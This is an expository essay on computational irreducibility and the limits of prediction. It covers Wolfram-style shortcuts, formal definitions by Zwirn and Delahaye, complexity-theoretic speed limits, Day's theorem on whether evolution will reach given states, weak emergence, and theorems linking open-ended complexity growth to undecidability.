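A shortcut predicts a process in fewer steps than the process itself takes, so running the same steps on a faster computer doesn't count as one. For example, if a soup of programs has no random events, someone can copy its bytes and schedule to a computer twice as fast and learn in six months what the soup will look like after a year. This works even if the soup is irreducible, because the copy carries out every step.

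Running a copy ahead requires copying the process and everything that influences it. A copy of a trading program, for instance, needs the prices that the original will receive, and these don't exist yet. If someone gives the original the copy's results, it has an input that the copy lacked, and the two may diverge. The copy also needs faster hardware, so nobody can run a copy ahead of a process that already uses the fastest computer available.

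The number of steps a computation takes depends on how much work each step does. Under the linear speed-up theorem, any multi-tape Turing machine that takes *f*(*n*) steps on inputs of length *n* can be replaced by one that does the same job in ε*f*(*n*) + *n* steps, for any fraction ε, however small. The new machine treats blocks of squares as single symbols from a larger alphabet, so each of its steps does the work of many. Constant factors in running time therefore reveal little about a process, and theorems about speed are normally stated without them.

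Cellular automata can be simulated slightly faster than by running them one step at a time. In *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition*, Natal and Al-saadi (2024) combine *k* steps of a rule into one larger rule, which depends on cells up to *k* away on each side. They store its output for every possible neighbourhood in a table, which lets them jump *k* rows at a time. The table quadruples in size with each extra step, so *k* can grow only about as fast as log *n*. This reduces the computing time for *n* steps from about *n*<sup>2</sup> to *n*<sup>2</sup>/log *n* for any one-dimensional automaton, including Rule 30.

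The gain depends on counting each look-up in a huge table as one step. The paper reports that on real hardware, well-optimised ordinary simulation is several times faster for any reasonable number of steps. The paper estimates that a version with *k* = 27, whose table would fill 4.5 petabytes, would overtake ordinary simulation after about 60 years. If look-ups are counted as single steps, no one-dimensional automaton would be irreducible under a definition that ruled out even a logarithmic saving, so a useful definition has to rule out only substantial savings.

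### A formal definition

Wolfram's original wording has another problem. Read literally, it requires that nobody can reach state *n* without going through each earlier state. But a program could run Rule 86, the mirror image of Rule 30, and reverse the last row. It would never produce Rule 30's intermediate rows, yet it would hardly count as a shortcut.

Zwirn and Delahaye tried several repairs that failed. The first used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Under this definition, an automaton is irreducible if the complexity of row *n* always exceeds that of the number *n* by some fixed amount. They rejected it because an automaton that merely adds a 1 to each end of the row can pass the test. Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length, not its running time. The rule, the starting row and *n* are always enough to produce row *n*, so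 if the starting row is simple, the complexity of row *n* can exceed that of *n* by at most a constant, whether or not there is a faster way to compute the row.

Bennett's logical depth does take time into account, since it is roughly the time that the shortest program for an object takes to produce it. Zwirn and Delahaye first considered requiring each row to be deeper than the last, but the depth of an irreducible automaton's rows might occasionally drop. They then considered requiring a depth of about *n*<sup>2</sup> for infinitely many rows. This fails for processes with small outputs. Each entry in the centre column of Rule 30 is a 0 or a 1, and a program that prints a single digit is short and fast, so no entry is deep. Any difficulty would lie in finding a single program that gives the right digit for every *n*, and depth doesn't measure that because it allows a different program for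 each state.

Their final definition concerns the route that a computation takes:

1. An enumerating machine for a process is a Turing machine that, given *n*, writes states 1, 2, 3 and so on up to *n* on its tape in order. It is efficient if no other enumerating machine for the process is faster by more than a constant factor.
2. An approximation of an enumerating machine writes data *r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub>, … , *r*<sub>*n*</sub> in order instead. A fixed helper program must be able to turn each *r*<sub>*i*</sub> into state *i* in a time that is negligible compared with the average time that an efficient enumerating machine spends on each state.
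3. A process is computationally irreducible if every machine that computes its *n*th state, for all *n*, is such an approximation.

They then prove that no machine can compute the states of an irreducible process faster than an efficient enumerating machine, apart from a constant factor. Any machine M that computes the states is by definition an approximation, so *r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub> and so on appear on its tape. A second machine can do the same as M but pause whenever an *r*<sub>*i*</sub> appears, call the helper and write down state *i*. The pauses add a negligible amount to the total time. The second machine is an enumerating machine, so it can't be substantially faster than the efficient one, and neither can M.

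The time limit on the helper turned out to be too strict. The helper's time must be negligible compared with the average time per row of an efficient simulation, which is about *n* steps for Rule 30. Row *n* has 2*n* + 1 cells, so the helper could not write it out in that time, and the mirror-image program would not count as an approximation. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, relaxes the limit to a constant multiple of the average time per state on the fastest machine of any kind. It also distinguishes strongly irreducible processes, where every state requires step-by-step computation, from irreducible ones, where infinitely many states do. A process that ran an irreducible computation at odd times and displayed a 1 at even times would be irreducible but not strongly irreducible.

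Both versions assume that a fastest machine exists. Blum's speed-up theorem shows that some functions have no fastest program, because for every program that computes them there is a much faster one. Zwirn restricts the definition to functions that have a fastest program, and notes that the known exceptions are artificial.

The theorem is conditional, and nobody has shown that any natural process meets the condition. That would require a proof about the route taken by every possible program, which is even harder than proving that none of them is fast. The 2011 paper lists candidates, including 2<sup>*n*</sup> in decimal notation, the *n*th prime number, Rule 30 and Rule 110. The first two have shortcuts. Repeated squaring reaches 2<sup>1024</sup> in ten multiplications and skips nearly all the smaller powers. Number theorists can count the primes below a given limit without listing them,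 which lets them find the *n*th prime without finding all the earlier ones.

Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, still describes the irreducibility of Rule 110 and of Langton's ant as unproved. The ant walks on a grid, turning right on black squares and left on white ones, and changes the colour of each square as it leaves. From an all-white grid, it wanders seemingly at random for about 10,000 steps, then builds a straight path by repeating the same 104 steps forever. Dividing by 104 is then enough to find its position at any later time, but an observer who stopped after 9,000 steps would have had no reason to expect this shortcut. Nobody has proved that the ant eventually builds such a path from every finite starting pattern.

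### Proved limits on speed

For some tasks, mathematicians have proved that no substantially faster method exists. The time hierarchy theorem says that machines can do strictly more when they have slightly more time. For example, some tasks take a machine about *n*<sup>2</sup> log<sup>2</sup> *n* steps on inputs of length *n*, and no machine can do them in *n*<sup>2</sup>. The proof resembles the one for the halting problem, with the addition of a clock:

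1. A program D receives the text of a program *p*, which is *n* characters long, and runs *p* on that text.
2. D counts its own steps and gives up after about *n*<sup>2</sup> log<sup>2</sup> *n* of them. Imitating *n*<sup>2</sup> steps of another program costs D only about log *n* times as many steps, so for large enough *n* it has time to do so.
3. If *p* gives an answer before D gives up, D gives a different one. Otherwise D answers 0.
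4. Suppose that a program *q* always gave the same answers as D but needed only *n*<sup>2</sup> steps. Add comments to *q* until its text is long enough for step 2. D can then follow *q* to the end and contradict it, so *q* does not give the same answers after all.

This makes Wolfram's argument about computers rigorous in one respect. Zwirn and Delahaye use the theorem to show that no method can predict an efficient universal machine's results more than about log<sup>2</sup> *n* times faster than the machine produces them. Some tasks can be done in slightly more than *n*<sup>2</sup> log *n* steps, but no machine can do them in *n*<sup>2</sup>. An efficient universal machine can simulate a machine that does such a task, but it runs slower by a factor of about log *n*, so it takes slightly more than *n*<sup>2</sup> log<sup>2</sup> *n* steps. If a method could predict the universal machine's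 results more than about log<sup>2</sup> *n* times faster than this, it would do the task in *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, contradicting the theorem. When *n* is a million, log<sup>2</sup> *n* is about 400, using binary logarithms.

This is a worst-case result about a method that must work for every program the universal machine might run. Many individual programs have excellent shortcuts. If a program only counts upwards, for example, we can work out its count after a billion rounds without running it. The result also doesn't cover Rule 30, which nobody has shown to be universal, or Rule 110 run from one fixed starting row.

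Moreover, the theorem limits only speed. It does not show that every program for D's task must pass through similar intermediate states, so it does not establish irreducibility in Zwirn and Delahaye's sense.

### Parallel computers

A cellular automaton updates all its cells at once, so a computer with one processor per cell could simulate *t* steps in *t* rounds. A forecaster with many processors would want to use far fewer rounds, which is possible for Rule 90. Each cell at step *t* depends only on whether the number of 1s among certain starting cells is odd or even, and the processors can determine this in about log *t* rounds by repeatedly combining values in pairs.

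Rule 110 probably has no such method. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that predicting it is P-complete. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be easily translated into it. If many processors could predict Rule 110 in a number of rounds comparable to log *t* or a fixed power of log *t*, they could solve every problem in P about as quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, but no one has proved that it isn't.

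Neary and Woods had to improve on Cook's universality proof to get this result. Cook's construction could simulate any computation, but the known methods of translating a Turing machine into it slowed the computation exponentially. That kind of universality is enough to make reachability undecidable, but it is almost no evidence about whether shortcuts exist, because nearly all of the automaton's steps might be overhead that a better method could skip. Neary and Woods found a translation with only a polynomial slowdown.

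Predicting the Game of Life is also P-complete. Its gliders can act as signals in a logic circuit, and working out the output of a given circuit is a standard P-complete problem.

P-completeness does not rule out large shortcuts. Even if the doubts about parallel computing are correct, a method might still predict *t* steps of Rule 110 in √*t* rounds, or 1,000 rounds for a million steps. P-completeness also does not show that the evolution of any particular starting row is hard to predict, because the starting row is part of the input.

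### Undecidable processes with shortcuts, and decidable ones without

Slowing down a universal machine, as described earlier, creates a shortcut but leaves its halting problem undecidable. Suppose its *k*th real step happens at time *k*<sup>2</sup>. By time one million it has taken only 1,000 real steps, so running the original machine for 1,000 steps gives its state. In general, finding the state at time *t* takes about √*t* steps.

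Reducing *t* steps to √*t* is a speedup far greater than log<sup>2</sup> *t*, but it does not contradict the limit on speeding up universal machines. That limit applies only to machines that imitate others efficiently, and this one needs a million steps to do a thousand steps of work. The 1985 argument that a system that can act as a computer has no shortcut therefore holds only if the system is an efficient computer as well as a universal one.

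The program D from the hierarchy theorem illustrates the opposite case. D has a clock that makes it stop on every input, so it is easy to predict whether it will stop. But no program can produce all of D's answers substantially faster than D does.

Finite processes provide a more natural example. In a 1985 paper, Wolfram considered a universal automaton confined to *N* cells. With two possible values per cell, it has 2<sup>*N*</sup> possible states, so running it for at most that many steps always determines a pattern's fate. The question is therefore decidable, but 100 cells have about 10<sup>30</sup> possible states, and running the process until it repeats could take longer than the age of the universe. The problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory limited to a fixed power of the input's length. Researchers therefore expect that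 every general method takes more than polynomial time, though this expectation also rests on a conjecture.

### Two conjectures that failed

A conjecture that no shortcut exists can go unrefuted for decades and still be false. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. A simple method takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could reduce the exponent below 2. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of *n* points. The standard method takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps, and a similar hypothesis was that no method could reduce the exponent below 3. Computer scientists trusted both enough to assume them when arguing that many other problems have no faster methods.

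In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted the 3SUM and APSP conjectures in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The exponent falls from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. In a note on the write-up, Vassilevska Williams explains that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened.

The new methods save little work in practice. For a million numbers, reducing the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 cuts the number of steps by about 1%, before counting any extra overhead. If "irreducible" means that no method lowers the exponent at all, a similar discovery could refute the claim for Rule 30 without making Rule 30 noticeably easier to predict. The claim could still be true if it means only that no method saves much work in practice, but that version would be harder to state precisely and even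 harder to prove. In either sense, the claim about Rule 30 has weaker support than the 3SUM hypothesis had, since far fewer people have looked for a shortcut.

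## A theorem on predicting which states evolution will never reach

For some processes, no method can determine, for every state, whether the process will ever reach it. In *Computability, Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and an inherent limit on the predictability*, Troy Day (2011) asked whether biological evolution is one of these processes. Day proved that complete prediction of an open-ended evolutionary process is possible if and only if evolution is "progressive", in a mathematical sense much broader than the everyday one.

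### Evolution as a sequence of numbers

Day's model population has a maximum size, and each member carries one piece of DNA of any length. Survival and reproduction depend only on the population's current genetic make-up. At first, the model leaves out chance. A population state records how many members carry each DNA sequence.

Every state can be given a whole number as its code. Listing all DNA sequences by length and then alphabetically (A, C, G, T, AA, AC and so on) gives each sequence a position. A population is then a list of these positions, with 0 for each vacant place, and a program can number these lists in turn. The 2011 preprint of the paper uses prime numbers instead, and its method mistakenly gives A and AA the same code. This doesn't affect the theorem, which needs only some numbering that a program can translate in both directions.

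Evolution is then a sequence of numbers, in which a rule G turns each number into the next: *E*(*n* + 1) = G(*E*(*n*)). Day assumes that a program can compute G, which means assuming that biologists have a perfect model of how one generation leads to the next. Evolution is open-ended if the sequence never returns to an earlier state. A complete theory, which Day calls "negation-complete", would determine for every possible state whether it ever occurs in the sequence.

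### The theorem and its proof

Evolution is progressive, in Day's sense, if a program can give every possible state a unique new code so that the code increases at every step. By the theorem, a complete theory exists exactly when evolution is progressive.

Suppose first that evolution is progressive. To find out whether a state *x* ever occurs:

1. Compute the new code of *x*, and call it *c*.
2. Run the process until its code reaches or passes *c*. This takes at most *c* steps, because the codes are whole numbers that rise every time.
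3. If *x* has appeared by then, the answer is yes. If not, *x* will never appear, because all later states have codes above *c*.

Now suppose instead that a complete theory exists. Go through the states in the order of their original codes and assign new ones:

1. If the theory shows that a state never occurs, give it the next unused odd number.
2. If the theory shows that it does occur, run the process until it appears, and give it twice the number of that step.

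The state at step *n* then has the code 2*n*, so the code rises by two at every step. The second instruction is safe to follow only because the theory has already shown that the wait will end.

For the states that occur, the new code is a clock. Every process that never repeats has a clock, even if it is not progressive. But for a non-progressive process, no program can both compute the clock and assign suitable codes to the states that never occur.

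The theorem closely resembles the textbook fact that an infinite set of whole numbers is decidable exactly when a program can list its members in increasing order. If a program can test for membership, it can go through 1, 2, 3 and so on and print the numbers that pass. Conversely, given a program that lists the members in order, we can test a number by waiting until the list reaches or passes it. Evolution produces its states in a fixed order, so Day renumbers the states instead of reordering them. As Day notes, the argument applies to any computable process that never repeats.

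### Two worked examples

Start at 6. If the current number is even, subtract 3, and if it is odd, add 9. The numbers fall at every second step, but the process is still progressive:

```
step        1   2   3   4   5   6   7
state       6   3  12   9  18  15  24
new code    2   4   6   8  10  12  14
```

The process visits every multiple of 3 and nothing else. The states that never occur are therefore 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 and so on, which have the codes 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and so on. We can find out whether state 10 ever occurs by running the process until its code passes 13, the code for state 10. This happens at step 7, and state 10 has not appeared by then, so it never will.

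The second example uses the halting problem. Number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and run them in turns, one step per turn, in the order 1, then 1, 2, then 1, 2, 3, and so on, so that every program gets unlimited turns. If program *k* stops on a given turn, the process enters state 2*k*. Otherwise it enters the lowest odd-numbered state that it has not yet used. Suppose that program 2 stops on its second step, program 3 stops on its first, and program 1 is still running:

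```
turn        1   2   3   4   5   6   7
program     1   1   2   1   2   3   1
state       1   3   5   7   4   6   9
```

No state recurs, and a program can compute the state at any step. But state 2 occurs only if program 1 eventually stops, state 8 only if program 4 does, and so on. A method for determining which states occur would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. By Day's theorem, it follows that no computable recoding makes the code rise at every step.

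In Day's model, each state must also determine the next, and here it does because each state occurs at most once. Given a state from the sequence, a program can rerun the process from the start until that state appears, then take one more step. The preprint uses the same method to prove that any undecidable set that a program can list is the set of states visited by some such process.

### What counts as progress

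Biologists who debate whether evolution progresses usually have fitness, body size or complexity in mind, and often look for trends in the historical record. Day requires a quantity that someone could define in advance, but the quantity need not have any obvious biological meaning.

One candidate is "free fitness", which never falls in a class of models that Yoh Iwasa published in 1988. Day objects that many different populations have the same free fitness, so evolution can continue indefinitely without changing it. A measure that never falls is enough if it eventually exceeds every whole number, even if many populations share each value. For example, if the total length of the population's DNA grew by at least one base per generation, one could rule out any particular population once the length exceeded that population's total. But free fitness may level off. Entropy doesn't help either,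 because the second law of thermodynamics applies to the whole physical system and allows the entropy of its living part to fall.

Day expects the theorem will rarely help anyone show that evolution is progressive or that a complete theory exists, and suggests that some readers may prefer to treat the theorem as a definition of progress.

### Will the 1918 influenza strain return?

Day's main example is whether the influenza strain that caused the 1918 pandemic will ever cause another. A model with only a few strains and a limited number of people has finitely many states, so one can run it until it settles down or repeats and check whether another pandemic occurred. But the smallest of the virus's eight genome segments has about 800 bases, which allows 4<sup>800</sup> sequences, a number with 482 digits. If the model allows unlimited new genomes, running it will eventually show the strain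 returning if it ever does, but may never show that it won't return.

Day concludes that even with a perfect model, this kind of question is unanswerable unless influenza evolution is progressive. This conclusion is too strong, because the theorem shows only that no single method works for every state. Someone might still prove that a particular strain cannot return, for example if it needs a gene that the virus has lost and no mutation in the model can restore. Day accepts elsewhere in the paper that complete theories of particular aspects of evolution may be possible.

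Conversely, progressive evolution would not guarantee an answer. An open-ended process never returns to an earlier population state, so the exact viral population of 1918 cannot recur. But the question is whether the strain will return in any population, and in Day's model infinitely many population states contain it. The method in the proof rules out only one state at a time.

Suppose each state in the halting example also includes a step counter, so that the sequence becomes (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 5), (4, 7), (5, 4), .... This process is progressive, because running it for 50 steps is enough to determine whether the state (50, 2) ever occurs. But whether the number 2 ever appears with any counter value still depends on whether program 1 stops, and no method can answer all such questions. Forecasts about a strain or a trait are more like the second question than the first.

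### Chance and finite populations

Real evolution involves chance, so an appendix to the preprint defines a state as feasible if it has a nonzero probability of occurring in some generation. The appendix assumes that each generation has finitely many feasible states and that a program can list them. Evolution is open-ended if every generation makes at least one new state feasible, and progressive if some recoding makes the lowest code among the newly feasible states rise each generation. The theorem and both halves of its proof still hold under these definitions.

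However, if mutation gives every state some tiny chance of occurring, every state is feasible and the question becomes trivial. Day replies that some genotypes may be truly lethal, and that a similar theorem probably holds for states whose probability exceeds a small threshold. This threshold version is a conjecture in the preprint. It is the version relevant to influenza, where the question is whether there is a significant chance of another pandemic.

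The number of possible populations on Earth is also finite, so in principle one could answer any question about a deterministic model of them by running it until it repeats. Day therefore considers a series of ever larger finite processes, each of which follows the same infinite process for η steps and then returns to an earlier state. A question counts as decidable in a revised sense if it can be answered within a fixed number of steps that does not depend on η. The preprint sketches a proof that the theorem also holds in this sense, using a code that rises until the process starts to repeat.

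This version reflects the idea that a good theory shouldn't need to search every possibility. But it concerns the whole series of processes, and a single biosphere has one fixed size. For that biosphere, the obstacle is the time a search would take. Day's theorem does not address whether a faster method exists, which is a question about irreducibility.

### Drug resistance and other forecasts that work

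Some evolutionary forecasts are reliable. For instance, resistance usually follows when doctors use a drug widely. Day distinguishes deductive predictions, which follow from a model of the underlying process, from inductive ones, which extend a pattern seen many times. Confidence about resistance is largely inductive, and Day says the theorem applies only to deductive predictions. But the theorem rules out any program that answers every question correctly, including one that learns from past cases. Inductive forecasting avoids the limit because forecasters accept some errors and ask only some of the questions.

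Day also suggests that evolution may be locally progressive, with some feature of the population changing in a consistent direction while the drug is in use. A simpler reason that forecasts of resistance are compatible with the theorem is that they predict something evolution will do. In a deterministic model, running the process long enough confirms every true forecast of this kind. The theorem limits forecasts that something will never evolve, such as resistance to a new drug.

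*Nothing in Evolution Makes Sense Except in the Light of Biology* contrasts the view that evolution is inherently unpredictable with the view that the right data would make it predictable.

The article examines what data a forecast would need for a given level of precision or timescale. Under Day's theorem, perfect data and a perfect model would be enough to predict the state in any given generation but might not be enough to show that a state will never occur, so the theorem fully supports neither view.

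In practice, missing information may make forecasts fail much sooner. Pence, in *Randomness, Chaos, and the Predictability of Evolution*, describes simulations by Michael Doebeli and Iaroslav Ispolatov in which the advantage of a trait depends on how crowded the population is. The probability of chaos rises with the number of traits that affect fitness and approaches 1 at about 75 traits, even if the environment never changes. Pence contrasts this with Richard Lenski's long-running experiment on *E. coli*, in which one lineage evolved the ability to feed on citrate. Lenski's team can thaw stored ancestors and test how often the ability evolves again, which gives them the large samples needed to forecast frequencies, but few natural populations offer anything similar.

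### Derivable only by simulation

Day's theorem concerns states that evolution never reaches, but philosophers have argued that many of the states a process does reach are predictable only by simulation. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, calls a large-scale feature of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the system's small-scale rules and external conditions, "but only by simulation". External conditions include the starting state and any chance events. Bedau intends this as a fact about which derivations exist, so even an imaginary calculator of unlimited speed would have to simulate the system.

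One of Bedau's examples is the R pentomino, a pattern of five live cells in the Game of Life that grows irregularly and emits gliders. The only known way to tell whether it would grow forever was to run it. It stops growing after 1,103 steps, when only stable patterns, simple oscillators and departing gliders remain. Establishing that it would never grow again took both the simulation and the observation that the remaining pieces are predictable and will never collide.

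Bedau's definition requires that no shortcut exist, which is as hard to prove for a particular pattern as irreducibility is for Rule 30. Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, tries to give the definition a firmer basis with a result by Samuel Buss, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis. They studied groups of simple automata that all receive the same input, 0 or 1, at each step. A global rule computes the next input from the number of automata that hold each value. A program can predict the system in polynomial time if the rule treats all values alike, but the prediction problem is PSPACE-complete if the rule refers to particular values. Huneman concludes that the difference between predictable and unpredictable systems is objective, and that even a deterministic system can lack a shortcut.

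Determinism alone would therefore not make the future of open-ended evolution easy to work out. But the result concerns the worst case for a class of artificial systems, and it rules out a fast general method for them only if some problems in PSPACE have no polynomial-time solution. Huneman treats the related claim that NP and PSPACE are different classes as a known fact, but it is also unproved. *Emergent Evolutionism, Determinism and Unpredictability* (Sartenaer, 2015) defends another way to separate determinism from predictability, which is older than chaos theory and does not depend on it.

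Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, objects that irreducibility rules out only forecasts that cover every case, extend over unlimited time or give every detail. Scientific forecasts never meet such high standards, so by that test every natural process would count as emergent. Under lower standards, irreducibility no longer guarantees that prediction will fail. For example, coarse-graining can turn an automaton with no known shortcut into one that is easy to predict, though it loses some detail.

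The objection works well against the claim that irreducible processes are unpredictable in general, but it doesn't show that every useful forecast is easy. The question of whether a given gene will be present in generation 10,000 has only two answers, so there may be no less precise version still worth asking. Many hard computing problems do have fast approximate solutions, as Tabatabaei Ghomi also points out, but for some of them even a rough approximation is as hard to find as the exact answer.

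A separate dispute is whether weak emergence is a feature of the world at all, though neither position changes how much work a forecast takes. Jessica Wilson objected in 2013 that a definition based on what one can derive describes only our knowledge. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* responds with an interpretation that does not depend on knowledge.

### Do the rules of evolution themselves change?

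Day assumes that one fixed, computable rule governs evolution. Beckage, Kauffman and colleagues, in *More complex complexity*, deny this and distinguish three orders of irreducibility. In first-order systems, such as a gas or a cellular automaton, the rules and the possible states stay fixed. In second-order systems, which include living things, both change as the system evolves. For example, feathers may first have kept dinosaurs warm and only later helped them fly. Flight then made new ways of life possible. Similarly, photosynthesis added oxygen to the air, which made aerobic respiration useful. Human societies are third-order systems, because people can also imagine new possibilities and act on them.

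Beckage and colleagues expect coarse-graining to lose more information at each order. They also claim that no algorithm can list all the possible functions of a biological trait in advance, and conclude that the evolution of the biosphere is "non-algorithmic". If they are right, Day's theorem does not apply to real evolution, because no program could carry out the rule G even for a single generation.

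They assert this conclusion without proving it, and their examples don't establish it. A system that follows a fixed rule can contain other rules that change, if it stores them as data. In the soup of programs, the instruction set stays fixed while the programs, which determine what happens to their neighbours, change. A program can also list every possible DNA sequence, although we couldn't tell from the list what each sequence would do in every future environment. Beckage and colleagues describe physical systems as following fixed rules, and organisms consist of physical parts, so they would need to explain why the biosphere, described completely in physical terms, would not follow fixed rules too.

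*Biological arrow of time* (2024) takes the opposite approach and treats open-ended evolution as a computation that keeps expanding its own space of problems. Day defends the assumption that evolution is computable, arguing that a purely mechanical process should be computable and that digital organisms seem to evolve by the same process. Day adds that even if biological evolution is not computable, biologists would still usually model it with computation, and the theorem would apply to any of those models that never repeat a state.

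## Theorems linking the growth of complexity to undecidability

Day's theorem covers any computable process that never repeats a state, even a program that only counts upwards. Few people would call counting open-ended in the way evolution is, because it doesn't grow more intricate. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, which requires the complexity of a system's states to keep rising without falling back much. They prove that no program can compute when such states occur. The implications for evolution depend on how one measures complexity and which states one counts.

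### Three measures of complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object *x*, written K(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million 0s has low complexity, because a short program can print 0 a million times. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself, because there are too few programs that short. The choice of programming language changes K(*x*) by at most a fixed number of bits. No program can compute K(*x*) for every *x*, although a search through short programs can find better and better upper bounds.

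By this measure random strings are the most complex, which is not what most people mean by complexity. Moshe Koppel's sophistication measures only the structured part of a description. It splits the description into a program that always finishes and its input data, keeps their total length close to the shortest possible, and counts only the length of the program. For the coin tosses, the program is "print the data" and the data is the whole record. For the million 0s, the program is "print this many 0s" and the data is the number 1,000,000. Both strings therefore have very low sophistication. A variant called coarse sophistication adds a penalty for descriptions that are longer than necessary, instead of allowing a fixed amount of extra length.

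The remaining measure uses busy beaver numbers. BB(*n*) is the longest running time among programs of at most *n* bits that eventually stop. It grows faster than any computable function. If we could compute an upper bound on BB(*n*), we could solve the halting problem by running a program for that long, since any program still running after that would never stop.

The busy beaver logical depth of an object is the lowest score of any program that outputs it. A program's score is the number of bits by which it exceeds the shortest such program, plus the smallest *j* for which BB(*j*) is at least its running time. The million 0s and the coin tosses are both shallow, because each has a fast program close to the minimum length. BB(100) has a depth of about 100. A program of about 100 bits can compute it, but only by running for about BB(100) steps, and a program that printed its digits directly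 would be vastly longer.

### Adaptation and strong open-endedness

In the model of Hernández-Orozco and colleagues, a computable rule gives a system's state at each time *t*, and the environment E is also a computable object. The system is adapted at time *t* if some program of at most ε bits can produce E from the system's state. For an organism that must find food on a grid, the state is the genome and the program is the set of biochemical rules that turn the genome into behaviour. The organism is adapted if these rules fit into ε bits and lead it to the food's coordinates, even if the genome contains no map.

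Being adapted once is too easy, because a program that lists every string will eventually list a description of the environment. A system converges if it is adapted at every moment from some time onwards. It converges weakly if it is adapted at infinitely many times, even if there are gaps between them. Weak convergence is a more realistic requirement when the environment keeps changing.

Open-endedness also comes in two strengths. In the ordinary version, every state is eventually followed by a more complex one. Counting meets this condition under Kolmogorov complexity, because only finitely many numbers have a complexity below any given level. The strong version also limits how far complexity may fall. It requires that a state's complexity, minus the size of its drop from the highest earlier level, eventually exceed any given number and stay above it.

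Counting fails the strong test because a counter keeps reaching numbers that are easy to describe. Most numbers just below 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> take about a million bits to specify, but 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> itself can be specified in a few words.

### When will a system stay adapted?

Suppose that a program D can test whether a system has converged by a given time. One can apply D to times 1, 2, 3 and so on, and output the first time that passes, δ. This procedure is itself a description of δ, so:

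K(δ) ≤ K(D) + K(system) + K(starting state) + K(E) + a constant

The earliest time from which the system stays adapted therefore can't be much more complex than the system, its environment and the test combined. If that time is much more complex than the system and environment alone, any test that finds it must be long, such as one with the answer written into it.

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues argue that such complex times exist, and that no computable formula limits how complex they can be. In their proof, a system displays the wrong state until some program T stops, then displays E from then on, so a general test for convergence would solve the halting problem. But the time when T stops is easy to describe as "run T and count the steps", so the construction shows that the wait can exceed any computable limit without showing that the time is complex.

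In a different system, the time at which adaptation becomes permanent is complex. This system runs all programs of up to *n* bits side by side and is adapted at every step except those at which one of them stops. It becomes permanently adapted just after step BB(*n*). When *n* is a million, describing the system takes a short program plus about 20 bits for *n*, but describing BB(*n*) takes nearly a million bits. Given BB(*n*), one can compute the output of every program of up to *n* bits that stops, and so find a string that none of them produces. If BB(*n*) had a description much shorter than *n* bits, a program of fewer than *n* bits could produce that string, which is a contradiction. An observer can tell at every step whether the system is adapted, but has no general way to tell whether it will stay adapted.

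### Which times are the adapted ones?

The main theorem of Hernández-Orozco and colleagues concerns a weakly converging system and the times δ<sub>1</sub>, δ<sub>2</sub>, δ<sub>3</sub> and so on at which it is adapted. If its adapted states show strong open-endedness under sophistication, coarse sophistication or busy beaver depth, then no program can compute δ<sub>*i*</sub> from *i*. A corollary goes further: no program can list infinitely many of these times, even if it may skip some. For sophistication, the argument runs as follows:

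1. Suppose that a program does compute δ<sub>*i*</sub>. Combine it with the system's rule to get a program P that turns *i* into the *i*th adapted state.
2. Most numbers *i* are random, in the sense that nothing much shorter than their binary digits describes them. For these, "P applied to *i*" is close to the shortest description of the state. A much shorter one would also give a short description of *i*, since one could run P on 1, 2, 3 and so on until that state appeared.
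3. In this description, P is the structure and *i* is the data. The sophistication of the state is therefore at most about the length of P, plus a term that grows like log log *i*. For the 10<sup>100</sup>th adapted state, log log *i* is only about 8.
4. There is no end of random numbers, so the sophistication of the adapted states keeps falling back to this low level, which strong open-endedness forbids.

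Running the system still gives its state at any time *t*, but no program can supply the right values of *t*. Similarly, a program that counts upwards reaches every busy beaver number, BB(1), BB(2), BB(3) and so on, although no program can list the times at which it reaches them.

The counter also shows that the theorem requires little of the system. At those moments its states have busy beaver depths of about 1, 2, 3 and so on, so this selection from its run is strongly open-ended. The states are also adapted if the environment is so simple that every state counts as adapted. The undecidability comes from the selection of times rather than from the counter itself.

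When the system and the environment are both computable, the complete set of adapted states, unlike a selection from it, cannot be strongly open-ended. This follows from the corollary because a program can list all the adapted times. It runs the system, tries every program of up to ε bits on each state, gives all these trials more and more steps, and lists a time whenever a trial outputs E. The proof above also applies to the full sequence of states of any computable system that never repeats, because a program can produce that sequence. Under these measures, a computable system can be strongly open-ended only in a selection of its states that no program can make, such as one that depends on an uncomputable environment.

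Hernández-Orozco and colleagues also call the behaviour of such systems irreducible, meaning that no program can derive the sequence of adapted behaviours from the initial rules. The theorem does not settle the separate question of whether a program can compute the state at time *t* in fewer than *t* steps.

### Chaitin's random walk through programs

To show that strong open-endedness is possible, the same paper adapts a model by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who wanted to prove that Darwinian evolution can work. In Chaitin's model the organism is a single program, and larger outputs make it fitter. A mutation is another program, which takes the organism's text and returns a new one. Mutations are chosen at random, and each extra bit of length halves a mutation's probability. If the mutated organism outputs a larger number, it replaces the old one; otherwise the search continues. The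 largest number that an *n*-bit program can output is roughly BB(*n*), so the organism always has room to improve by growing longer.

Progress in this model amounts to finding the binary digits of Ω, the probability that a program written by tossing coins will stop. The first *n* digits of Ω are enough to find BB(*n*). The method is to run all programs in parallel and add up the probabilities of those that have stopped, until the total reaches the number given by the *n* digits. Any program of up to *n* bits that is still running at that point will never stop, because if it stopped, its probability would push the total above Ω.

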